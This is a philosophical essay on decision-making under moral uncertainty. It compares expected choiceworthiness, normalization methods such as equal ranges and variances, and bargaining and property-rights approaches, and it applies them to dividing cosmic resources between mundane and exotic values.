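Critics take results like these as a reason to reject MEC. Baker (2024) gives a simple example in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. Under a moderate theory, held with a credence of 0.99999, one option has a choiceworthiness of 10 and another has 5. Under a fanatical theory, held with a credence of 0.00001, the same options have 5 and 1,000,000. The first option's expected choiceworthiness is about 10 and the second's is about 15, so under MEC people should choose the second, even though they are 99.999% sure it is wrong. As Makins notes, some philosophers call this "swamping" and reserve "fanaticism" for theories with infinite stakes, but Baker uses "fanaticism" for both.

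*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism formally. A set of theories is *dominant* if it alone would produce the same ranking of options as all the theories together, while the remaining theories would produce a different one. A decision rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any starting theories and any options, we could add a dominant set of theories with a combined credence of at most k. A rule is *Pascalian* if it is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5, however small. The paper proves that MEC is Pascalian, using the idea that we can always add a theory with differences in value so large that it determines the ranking.

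They illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to save people from only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room. Four people live in the left room, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home. Under a utilitarian theory, held with a credence of 0.99, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under a theory that requires saving anyone in plain danger, held with a credence of 0.01, the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. MEC gives −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right.

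Szabo and colleagues offer two alternatives. The *k-trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a credence of k at either end, and averages the rest. This prevents fanaticism from theories with a combined credence of k or less. The *weighted median* takes the middle score and is never fanatical. Both would send the robot left, provided the trimmed mean uses a k of at least 0.01. But under the median, once one theory has more than half the credence, no other theory counts, however much is at stake. Szabo and colleagues therefore lean towards trimming with a moderate k.

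With equal credence in the mundane and exotic theories, neither the median nor the trimmed mean changes the allocation. Neither theory has little enough credence to trim, and the median of two equally weighted scores is their average, so exotic use still gets 97 units at c = 0.01. But if credence in the mundane theory rises to 51%, the median gives mundane use all 100 units. A trimmed mean with k at 10% gives exotic use nothing when the exotic theory has a credence of 10%, but 91 units when it has 11%. These rules make some sense for choosing a room, but when they are used to divide a cosmos, a tiny change in credence can shift most of the resources.

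Treating the theories as bargainers may do better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than MEC, though they tentatively prefer MEC overall. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant tentatively prefers bargaining and says MEC seems to push people towards a fanatical concern with the far future.

### Moral commitment and self-interest

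Makins attributes swamping to the source of MEC's values. Decision theory normally starts from what a person wants, but MEC takes its values straight from moral theories, as if people cared only about morality. People compromise between their moral commitments and their own interests, which is not irrational, even if it is sometimes morally wrong. Makins would replace each theory's score for an option with how much the person would want that option if they supposed the theory were true, and then average these desires, weighted by the person's credence in each theory.

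On this proposal, c describes a person's priorities. Even supposing that only pleasure has value, someone might want to keep the Earth more than they want another planet's worth of bliss. Their c can then be modest, however high the stakes are under hedonism. Makins accepts that a person's desires could be extreme enough to still dominate their decisions, but sees little wrong with that, since the desires are their own. The proposal also fails for anyone who holds that a sincere moral judgement always overrides every other motive.

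Makins explains well why keeping the Earth needn't be irrational. But whether exotic values *deserve* more of the cosmos is a moral question, and people's reluctance to give up their home doesn't settle it. Self-interest also has little bearing on most of the resources to be divided, since hardly anyone has a personal stake in a galaxy a billion light years away.

### Is fanaticism a special problem for MEC?

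MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism also arises under ordinary factual uncertainty, so whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. In Pascal's mugging, the standard example, a stranger promises an astronomical reward if you hand over your wallet. If you maximise expected value and give the promise any credence at all, a large enough reward makes it rational to hand the wallet over.

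The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard remedies and finds problems with both. One is to ignore very small probabilities. But any threshold seems arbitrary, and we can push a risk below it by splitting the risk into finer possibilities. Small risks also add up, so ignoring each of them can lead to almost certain disaster.

The other remedy is to bound value. If the value of saving lives has an upper limit, then for some number of lives, a given chance of saving that many is better than a 1% smaller chance of saving *any* finite number. Baker adds that a bound on how much moral stakes count can hide enormous differences between theories. Suppose one option is better by 100,000 points according to a theory with 49% credence, and the other is better by 10,000 points according to a theory with 51%. If anything above 100 points counts as roughly 100, the second option wins,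 although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory.

There is also a direct argument for letting small chances of vast goods count. Suppose we can either benefit one of n people, chosen at random, or take a one-in-n chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance either way and gets more under the second option, so the second seems better for everyone. If n is a billion, choosing it means giving up a certain good for a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge one. But fully accepting fanaticism has odd consequences too. We would have to rank some gambles above each of their possible results, and people with such preferences will sometimes give something up to avoid learning something.

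Baker doubts that solutions for factual uncertainty carry over to moral uncertainty. We may *know* that the mugger is lying, and on some accounts of rational choice we can ignore what we know to be false. But we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. The hardest to dismiss are amplified versions of familiar theories. The mugger's story fits badly with our other beliefs about the world, but an amplified theory explains our moral judgements exactly as well as the original does, so only raw intuition counts against it. In the two-theory example with c at 0.01, giving a thousandth of the credence in the mundane theory to a version with a million times the stakes would cut exotic use from 97 units to less than a tenth of a unit.

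Defenders of MEC can still say that the point of moral hedging is to be sensitive to stakes. People insure their homes even when they think the chance of ever making a claim is below 1%, and we don't consider this fanatical. Greaves and Ord ask whether their results are more like insurance or more like the mugging. They grant that a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not determine anyone's decisions. But they think an honest enquirer should have at least 1% credence in the total view or its close relatives, and they don't think these views' recommendations about extinction and space are repugnant.

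They are less comfortable with a more theoretical result. On MEC, even a tiny credence in the total view implies that for any population of wonderful lives, some far larger population of lives barely above the relevant threshold would be the better choice. This seems to them much closer to the mugging, but they think MEC needs only a limited repair for cases of extremely low probability and extremely high stakes.

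By their test, giving exotic use 97 units at equal credence is more like insurance, because the credence is high and the loss by mundane standards is about 3% of what the whole cosmos could provide. Giving up the last 3 units, which include the Earth, is different even at equal credence. The mundane theory then loses everything for a gain of about 3% on the exotic theory, and the only justification is a c of 10 or more, which itself needs a basis.

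## Does giving every theory an equal say remove the advantage?

If neither theory specifies how large c is, we could choose it so that neither theory dominates. This is the purpose of the principle of equal say. Several philosophers have tried to make the principle exact by rescaling each theory's scores until some statistic, such as the gap between the best and worst scores, is the same for every theory. In the two-theory example, exotic use still gets most of the 100 units under all four main rules, provided that every way of dividing the units counts equally, even though such rules seem certain to defeat an argument from greater range.

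### Equal ranges

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the simplest rule in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). In any choice, it treats the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst option as equally bad. If c(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on some theory, the rescaled value is

(c(A) − worst) / (best − worst)

which always lies between 0 and 1. We then apply MEC to the rescaled values. MacAskill and colleagues liken this to range voting, in which each voter gives every candidate a score from, say, 0 to 10. Lockhart defended it as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories", and compared it to democracies, which count votes equally however strongly the voters feel.

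In the two-theory example, the mundane range is 0.999 and the exotic range is 100c, so making the ranges equal sets c to 0.00999, whatever we thought it was before. Nardo's doubt about greater range therefore can't arise. But mundane use still gets only 3.06 units, because rescaling doesn't change the shape of either curve. A defender of exotic values does lose any case for taking the last 3 units.

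Equal ranges can also give theories very unequal influence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows this with the old case of a murderer at the door, in which someone could save her family by lying. She has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose values stop at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If we equalise ranges across every choice she might face, a lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She must then tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only one in a hundred million. This happens because the absolutist theory sorts almost everything into permitted and forbidden, so each lie spans its whole range, while saving a family spans a minute part of the utilitarian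 range.

### Equal variances

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising variance instead. The rescaled value of an option is

(c(A) − μ) / σ

where μ is the theory's average score and σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

σ² = w₁(c(A₁) − μ)² + w₂(c(A₂) − μ)² + …

Each w is an option's weight in the calculation, and the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call the result a z-score and often use it to compare quantities that have no common unit.

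Their main argument starts from the fact that a theory giving every option the same score never affects a decision. We might therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its two scores. Theories that score both options the same lie along the diagonal. A theory that scores the options −4 and 1 is five times as far from the diagonal as one that scores them 3 and 4. With any number of equally weighted options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories at equal distances have equal variance.

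That assumes we measure distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the distances along each axis, the same argument supports equalising the average distance from the median option. If we count only the largest distance along any axis, it supports equalising the ranges, as Lockhart proposes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats all directions alike, but they grant that it isn't obviously correct.

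Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also borrow the concept of voting power, which is the probability that one person's vote decides an election when the others are equally likely to vote in every possible way. By analogy, a theory's power depends on what a little extra credence in it would change. If we count only the probability of changing the decision, we should rescale the theories so that the average difference between two options is the same for each. But the size of the improvement also matters, since a utilitarian has far more reason to want the right decision about a million deaths than about a pinprick. If we multiply the probability by the size of the improvement, measured on the same rescaled values that we use for the decision, only equal variance gives every theory the same power. Since this argument and the earlier one can both support variance, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively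 prefer it.

Giving every theory equal variance doesn't guarantee that the woman may lie to save the family of four from the murderer. If a theory sorts options into two groups, the gap between the groups is always at least two standard deviations. With 1% credence in that theory, she may lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is below about 200 lives. That standard deviation depends on how much weight the calculation gives to choices that affect millions.

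### Which options count

If every division of the 100 units counts equally in the two-theory example, the standard deviation is 0.031 on the mundane theory and 28.9c on the exotic one, so the variances are equal when c is about 0.00107. Mundane use then gets 9.6 units, three times as many as under equal ranges. About 99% of the possible divisions give mundane values at least nine tenths of their ceiling, so the mundane scores bunch near the top. Stretching them to match the spread of the exotic scores makes the mundane range more than nine times the exotic range. Equal variance does allow one theory to have a greater range, but in this example it is the mundane theory.

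Now suppose that only divisions giving mundane use between 0 and 1 unit count, perhaps because no one seriously proposes more than Nardo's 1%. The mundane theory's scores vary a lot within these limits, with a standard deviation of 0.183, compared with 0.289c for the exotic theory. Setting the two equal raises c to 0.63, and mundane use gets 0.3 units. Over the full 100 units, the exotic range is then 63 times the mundane range.

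| Statistic made equal | c, counting 0–100 units | Mundane units | c, counting 0–1 unit | Mundane units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.00999 | 3.1 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Variance | 0.00107 | 9.6 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Average difference between two options | 0.00030 | 18.3 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.00022 | 21.2 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The choice of statistic matters less than the choice of options. Switching from range to distance from the median multiplies the mundane units by at most about seven, while narrowing the options divides them by 32 under equal variance. Philosophers have argued for one statistic over another, but we can't use those arguments to decide which divisions of the cosmos to count.

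A related problem arises even when everyone agrees on what the options are. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that score four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. Suppose the fourth option turns out to be two options with no morally relevant difference. If all five options count equally, the variances become 59 and 66, and to make them equal again we have to shrink the scores of the theory that favours the fourth option. Splitting that option's weight between its two versions solves the problem by keeping both variances at 54.

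This solution works, but it makes the result depend on the weights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that there is a principled way to set them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using a person's fundamental prior, meaning their credences about possible options before seeing any evidence. If reason determines those credences, we would still have to find out what they are. If it doesn't, they are just a fact about the person's psychology. In that case, two people who agree about every moral and physical question could disagree about whether the Earth's neighbourhood should have 9.6% of the cosmos or 0.3%, only because they began with different expectations about which choices they would face.

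### Choices that conflict

Lockhart's rule is *narrow*, meaning that it rescales the theories separately for each choice. A *broad* rule rescales them once, across all the choices a person could face. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Andrew Sepielli (2013) objects that the narrow version makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available, and gives inconsistent values to the same action.

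Both problems appear in the two-theory example. Suppose we can give mundane use either 1 unit or 10. With equal credence and equal ranges, the two options tie. If we add the option of giving mundane use nothing, c becomes 0.099 and 1 unit is better than 10. If we instead add the option of giving it all 100 units, c becomes 0.0009 and 10 units are better than 1. Adding an extreme option that no one would accept can therefore change which of two moderate options is better.

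MacAskill and colleagues reply that they use such rules only to reach a decision when there is no true comparison between the theories, so a change in the exchange rate isn't a contradiction. That answers the charge of inconsistent values, but a person who follows a narrow rule may still make a series of choices that no theory supports.

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example that can be adapted to mundane and exotic values. Someone has equal credence in a mundane theory and an exotic theory. They are about to read a new argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%, but they don't know which. If the argument supports the mundane theory, they will choose between an option that scores 5 on the mundane theory and 1 on the exotic theory, and a compromise that scores 4 on each. If it supports the exotic theory, they will choose between an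 option that scores 1 on the mundane theory and 5 on the exotic theory, and the same compromise.

With only two options, narrow rules that equalise range or variance treat the stakes as equal, so this person follows whichever theory has reached 60%. But if the mundane theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it. The expected mundane value of this policy is then

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

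while always compromising would give 4. The same is true on the exotic theory. Before reading the argument, the person can be certain that always compromising has the higher expected value, whichever theory is correct. Gustafsson also gives a version in which the later stakes don't depend on which theory the argument supports, so the problem isn't an artefact of that assumption.

One way out is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. If we apply equal ranges to whole plans, the compromise plan ranks highest. Gustafsson objects that sticking to a plan means ignoring new moral evidence and giving one moment special authority over all later ones. It also makes today's decision depend on options that are no longer available.

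A broad rule with fixed weights avoids the problem more simply, because it never changes the exchange rate between theories. Gustafsson notes that MEC can't lead to such sequences as long as that rate stays the same, even if it is arbitrary. He still finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the credences they started from, and he reports another philosopher's complaint that the weights are ad hoc. Both complaints are fair, but Gustafsson thinks MEC with a partly arbitrary rate might be the best available approach.

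In 2020, William MacAskill and Toby Ord published a book and a paper on this question, with different co-authors, that reach opposite conclusions. The paper argues for broad rules, because every narrow one can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices, and because a narrow rule can't account for some decisions having higher stakes on one theory than on another. The book tentatively favours narrow rules, partly because no one could say where an option ranks among all conceivable ones. For dividing the cosmos, the case for a broad rule seems stronger, because settling 20 billion galaxies would take a long series of decisions, and a narrow rule could change the exchange rate at each one.

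### Three views and four outcomes

The choice of rule can also reverse a decision about how much risk to take. Forethought shows this with its three versions of utilitarianism. If we assume they agree on the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, they assign the following values.

| Version | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
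| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Ceiling and floor | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Ceiling only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

If we give the three versions equal credence, a guaranteed common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.533. It is therefore as good as a gamble with a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future and a 46.7% chance of extinction.

The next table compares the ambitious plan, which has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia, with the cautious plan, which has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia. In the table, near-best counts as best and dystopia counts as worst. Under each rule, extinction scores 0 and a guaranteed best feasible future scores 1, so the rows are comparable.

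| What the three versions share | Ambitious plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | −333 | 0.53 |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Variance, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Variance, mostly good outcomes | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise chain of comparisons | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In the row for mostly good outcomes, the best future and the common-sense utopia each have a 48% probability, and extinction and the worst future each have a 2% probability.

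The first row looks so different because of one number, the −10,000 in the version with only a ceiling. Once the shared gap includes the worst future, that version has to be scaled down about ten-thousandfold, and the ambitious plan comes out ahead. In Forethought's own calculation, the plans are nearly equal under the variance rule, with the cautious one slightly ahead. The row for mostly good outcomes gives a similar result, but the order reverses with four equally likely outcomes, so choosing the variance rule doesn't by itself determine which plan comes out ahead.

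Forethought tentatively concludes that unbounded views should carry more weight because the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on those views. This holds whether theories are compared by variance or through the chain of comparisons. But the chain connects only theories that value the same thing, so for theories without shared content, the conclusion depends on the variance method.

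The result also depends on how likely the best futures are in the prior. With four equally likely outcomes, the gap is 1.41 standard deviations on the unbounded view and 1.27 on the view with a ceiling and a floor, so the unbounded view has slightly more weight. With mostly good outcomes, the gap is 1.86 on the unbounded view and 3.25 on the bounded view, so the bounded view has more weight. As with the 100 units, this is because the values of the outcomes differ little on a bounded view when most of them are good, and equalising variances magnifies the differences.

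If very good and very bad futures are rare, Forethought's conclusion is much safer. If the best and worst futures each have a 1% chance, and extinction and a common-sense utopia each have a 49% chance, the gap is about 7.1 standard deviations on the unbounded view and 2.4 on the view with both bounds. That rarity fits Forethought's main thesis, that a near-best future is a narrow target. But the thesis is about what will happen if civilisation survives, while the weights are supposed to come from credences held before any evidence. Someone could accept the thesis and still have a fundamental prior under which bounded views carry more weight.

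### The size of the universe

Forethought rejects all three rules that equalise a gap between two extreme outcomes, because they depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under one of these rules, anyone who learned this would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight, even in choices whose effects were already known, which Forethought calls absurd.

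Suppose a discovery increases the stock in the two-theory example from 100 units to 100 billion. Equal ranges then reduce c to a billionth of its former size, and mundane use rises from about 3 units to 100,000, whereas with a fixed c it would have stayed at about 3. Exotic use still gets 99.9999% of the larger cosmos, but the result is absurd for the original 100 units. Exotic use got 97 of them before the discovery, and afterwards mundane use would get them all if they were the ones nearest home. On a linear theory, those 97 units are worth as much as before, however many others exist. The ample compensation that exotic values receive elsewhere is a reason for two parties to strike a deal, but it doesn't show that a galaxy matters less because astronomers have found more of them.

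Switching to variance doesn't by itself solve the problem. If we recalculate the variances over every division of the larger stock, c falls by a factor of about 30 trillion and mundane use gets 54 million units. Fixing the weights in advance, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend, keeps c from changing when we learn that the stock is larger. We could also fix in advance the options used to equalize ranges, so the size of the universe is a stronger objection to updating the scale than to using ranges.

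But fixing the options in advance means deciding which sizes of universe to include, and this does raise a special difficulty for range. Sepielli points out that unbounded theories such as total utilitarianism have no best possible option, since adding another happy person always makes things better. We therefore can't equalise ranges over everything conceivable. Stopping at some finite size also gives strange results. If we equalise ranges over a cosmos about a thousand times as large as ours, c becomes so small that mundane use gets all 100 of our units.

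Normalizing by variance can work for an unbounded theory if the weights of extreme options fall fast enough, as MacAskill and colleagues explain. Suppose a theory is linear, and the probability that the cosmos is at least a given size falls to a quarter each time that size doubles. The theory's variance is then infinite, and the rule can't assign it a scale. The probability has to fall faster than this, and in a prior set before any astronomical evidence, it might not.

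### When the stakes really differ

All these rules assume that theories should have equal influence. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, raised the oldest objection to this assumption, arguing that Lockhart's rule is implausible because it treats theories equally even when more rightness is at stake on one than on another.

The complaint is convincing when two theories share some content. In the earlier example, a world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 if only humans count and 500 if animals count for half as much as humans. If the choice is whether to save that world, equal ranges require its value to be the same on both theories, so each human life must count for a fifth as much on the theory that includes animals. But people who come to believe that animals matter don't usually conclude that humans matter 80% less.

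MacAskill and colleagues largely accept this, since they apply equal say only where theories can't truly be compared, and so there is no real difference in stakes to discard. This seems the right place for the principle, but it means equal say can't refute the argument from greater capacity where that argument is strongest. If the mundane and exotic theories both value happiness for the same reason, we can compare them directly, and evidence that digital minds produce more happiness per galaxy should count in full. Equal say is useful for weighing human communities against a pattern in matter that no one understands, but it was never clear what it would mean for that pattern to produce more value.

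Some people might want to equalise influence even where a true comparison exists, to prevent fanaticism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, this person must not lie even to save billions of people. Rescaling can prevent that result, but only by overriding what is really at stake on each theory. Anyone who accepts this protection against exotic values must also accept it against ordinary ones. Someone may believe that their own child matters more than any number of distant galaxies, and the rule would give that conviction no more weight than a hedonist's interest in one more star.

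## Do bargaining, voting or equal endowments favour the more productive theory?

Several philosophers propose treating rival moral theories like two heirs dividing an estate. The heirs don't have to settle which of them will enjoy it more, because each only needs to know which divisions they would accept. Similarly, these methods don't require knowing how many mundane units of value an exotic unit is worth. Some of them still give exotic values nearly everything, but not because those values are more productive.

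### The product of gains

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt represent each theory by an imaginary agent and use the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over the fallback, with credences as exponents. They mention the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as an alternative but don't develop it. It gives each agent the same fraction of the most that agent could gain without leaving the other worse off than the fallback.

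Suppose we have equal credence in the mundane and exotic theories, and the fallback is that each gets nothing. The Nash solution is then the r that maximises

r/(r + 0.1) × c × (100 − r)

which is the r that satisfies r² + 0.2r = 10, or about 3.06 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires

[r/(r + 0.1)] ÷ [100/100.1] = (100 − r)/100

and this simplifies to the same equation. Either way, each theory gets 96.9% of the value it would get from having everything.

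The size of c makes no difference. To see why in general, multiply every value on the exotic theory by a positive number k. The fallback's value is multiplied too, so an exotic gain of g becomes kg. If m is the mundane gain and p is the credence in the exotic theory, the Nash product becomes

m¹⁻ᵖ × (kg)ᵖ = kᵖ × m¹⁻ᵖ × gᵖ

Since kᵖ is the same for every division, it doesn't change which division has the largest product. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, k multiplies both the exotic gain and the largest possible exotic gain, so it cancels.

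Maximising expected choiceworthiness with equal ranges also gave 3.06 units. The three methods agree because, in this example, the curve of possible divisions looks the same when we plot each theory's value as a percentage of its maximum and swap the axes. Any rule that treats the two theories alike therefore picks the point where the percentages match. If mundane value instead grew with the square root of the units, Nash would give mundane use 33 units, Kalai–Smorodinsky 38, and expected choiceworthiness with equal ranges 25.

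So a theory's share under bargaining depends on the shape of its value function, which Lloyd objects to in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. In the earlier example of the donor, a theory that favours global health has 60% credence and one that favours future generations has 40%. Suppose that the value of health spending grows with its square root, that the other theory is linear, and that the fallback is a lottery for the whole budget, which each theory wins with a probability equal to its credence. The health agent would accept as little as 36% of the money for certain in place of a 60% chance of all of it. This weakens its position, and Nash bargaining gives it only half the budget. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's share should depend on its attitude to risk.

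The mundane agent is in a much weaker position. It values an even chance of all 100 units no more than about 0.1 units for certain. It ends up with 3.06 units because it needs so little, and it would get the same amount even if each of its units produced a million times as much value as one of the exotic agent's.

### Choosing a fallback

Theories don't actually negotiate, so someone has to choose the fallback that applies if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available result according to each theory, a lottery weighted by credence, and doing nothing. In the two-theory example with equal credence, all three fallbacks lead to 3.06 units, at least if doing nothing means leaving all the resources unused.

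A fourth candidate for the fallback is an equal split, which gives each agent 50 units. Because there is only one resource and nothing else to trade, any transfer would make one agent worse off, so the equal split stands. Mundane use then gets 16 times as much as before. Bargaining theory doesn't need c, but the choice of fallback now matters about as much as c did.

A bad enough fallback can even bring back fanaticism. Suppose we have 1% credence in one theory and 99% in another, and they disagree about which of two options is better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the condition under which Nash bargaining picks the option that the 1% theory favours. If the 1% theory values the fallback the same as its less favoured option, the 99% theory must value the fallback below both options by more than 99 times the gap between them. The 99% theory's agent will then concede almost anything to avoid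 a breakdown.

If each theory gets nothing when bargaining fails, Nash bargaining is much less fanatical. Someone with 1% credence in the exotic theory would give it 73 units, since the remaining 27 are enough to achieve nearly all the mundane value possible. At a credence of one in a million, exotic use gets about a tenth of a unit, however large c is, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness gave it everything once c reached about ten million.

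Bargaining is also less sensitive to small differences in productivity when both theories are linear. In the earlier case of hedonists and temple builders, a 1% difference decided who got all 100 units. Nash bargaining gives each theory 50. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that an even split and a coin toss for everything have the same expected value on linear theories, so Nash bargaining ranks them equally. They doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget would be equally happy to toss a coin for it. Lloyd is less sure that this is a defect. It seems a serious one when 20 billion galaxies are at stake, because a rule meant to find a compromise shouldn't allow one side to get everything and the other nothing.

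### Why trade separates near from far

With a second resource, the agents have something to exchange. Nardo gives an example with proximal and distal resources. On the mundane theory, all the proximal resources are worth 100 and all the distal ones are worth 1. On the exotic theory, the values are the other way round. If x and y are the shares of proximal and distal resources in exotic use, then

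mundane value = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic value = x + 100y

An equal split of both resources gives each agent 50.5. If the mundane agent then trades a tenth of the distal resources for a tenth of the proximal ones, each agent loses 0.1 and gains 10. They can repeat the trade until the mundane agent has all the proximal resources and the exotic agent has all the distal ones. Each then has 100, which is 49.5 more than under the equal split.

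Neither agent can gain by changing this division without the other losing much more. If the mundane agent took back 1% of the distal resources, it would gain 0.01 and the exotic agent would lose 1, so the product of their gains would fall. The example is symmetric and the two agents gain equally, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same division.

With these figures, the exotic agent could be a total utilitarian who values all galaxies equally, near or distant, provided the distal region has 100 times as many. Voluntary exchange from equal endowments then leads to roughly the 99/1 split that Nardo calls fair. The exotic side gets most of the galaxies because the mundane side prefers its home to a billion places it will never visit, and multiplying the exotic values by a thousand would not change the split.

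The result depends on negotiating over both resources at once. If the agents bargain over the proximal resources alone, and get nothing if they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives each of them half. Bargaining separately over the distal resources also splits them equally, so each agent ends up with 50.5 when it could have had 100.

The result of bargaining can depend on which choices are grouped together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but strongly favours reducing extinction risk, while common sense slightly favours helping the homeless but is strongly against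 killing. Bargaining over both choices together leads Jenny to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is nearly the best outcome on both theories, whereas bargaining over them separately leads her to toss a coin for each. No one can plan every future choice at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping is arbitrary.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that we should group together whatever the person can decide now. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once. It is less clear that this helps with the cosmos, since no one can now decide how people will use a galaxy they won't reach for billions of years. But a society could decide on a general rule, such as reserving the nearest galaxies for mundane use, and that would be enough for the exchange in Nardo's example.

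### Shares that follow credence

Under Lloyd's property rights approach, the agents start with shares in proportion to credence, which they can then use, trade or make contracts about. The donor therefore gives 60% of the money to global health and 40% to future generations, regardless of how much either cause achieves per dollar.

Dividing money in this way could be just a bad habit, like that of investors, who often spread their savings evenly over whatever funds a company offers. They may put four-fifths of their savings into bonds if offered four bond funds and one stock fund, but only one-fifth if offered four stock funds and one bond fund. Lloyd accepts that the investors' habit is irrational, but reports that the intuition in favour of dividing money between moral theories survives reflection much better. That is weak evidence that the intuition is sound, though a division based on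 credence at least doesn't change when someone relabels the options.

Contracts can also cover choices at different times. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and will have another 100 later. The first choice matters much more under one theory, and the second matters much more under the other. If each theory's agent controls half the units both times, each gets a value of 750. If they agree that each will control all the units in the period that matters more under its theory, each gets 1,100.

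The Nash solution depends on how each theory ranks gambles, and some theories don't rank them in the way it requires. Lloyd therefore proposes a rule that uses only each agent's ranking of the deals. The rule covers every efficient deal that leaves no one worse off than their endowment. An agent's score for a deal is the fraction of these deals that the agent likes no better than that one, and the rule selects the deal whose lowest score is highest. In Nardo's example, this rule also gives the proximal resources to mundane use and the distal ones to exotic use.

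Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the endowments but use the Nash solution to choose between deals. They illustrate this with Jane, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, which opposes creating new people. One charity she could fund helps people have children and another provides contraception. If she splits her money between them, the effects cancel out. Both theories see some value in a third charity, which distributes malaria nets. If f, b and n are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, birth control and nets, the value of her donations is

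10f − 10b + 3n on total utilitarianism, and

−10f + 10b + 3n on anti-natalism.

On both theories, the even split is worth 0 and giving everything to nets is worth 3. The product of the gains from giving everything to nets is 3 × 3 = 9, the highest possible.

For things that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each agent a tradable lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. If we have to assign the Earth as a whole, the exotic agent would have an even chance of getting it, but would gladly trade that chance for a few more distant galaxies. When no trade is possible, the lottery can produce disturbing results. Someone with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of having to do it. One member of the team finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they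 offer a version in which the person does whatever the lottery makes most likely.

### Does this waste resources?

Dividing resources by credence can waste them, as Jane's case shows. Contracts solve this problem in her case but not in the one-resource example, where the mundane agent keeps 50 units although 40 of them add almost no value. The exotic agent wants those 40 but has nothing to offer in return, and the mundane agent still slightly prefers to keep them.

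A defender of property rights can challenge the natural complaint that this is a waste by asking for the standard of comparison. Comparing fractions assumes that the two maxima are equally valuable, and comparing absolute amounts requires a value for c. Without a common scale, we can say only that the exotic side wants the units and the mundane side won't give them up. The complaint has more force for a single person who is uncertain between the two theories, because that person, unlike the mundane agent, has a reason to care how much the exotic theory loses.

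The stronger objection is that the property rights theory ignores the size of the stakes even when they can be compared. Lloyd considers someone who moves credence from one theory to a version of it on which every difference in value is 100 times as large. Under the property rights theory, this person should act as before. Lloyd replies that comparisons between theories are never possible, and that when we say killing animals would be much worse if they had rights, we mean it would be much worse relative to some other wrong, such as killing a human. Lloyd also denies that a utilitarian who comes to count animals must value humans as much as before. The new theory might give human welfare less weight, since humans are no longer all that matters.

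This reply seems to prove too much, because it would leave each side's endowment unchanged even if both theories valued happiness for the same reason and we discovered that digital minds produce 100 times as much of it per galaxy as humans do. That is easier to accept when the endowments belong to different people, who may own things they use badly, than when they belong to theories held by one person who is trying to do the right thing.

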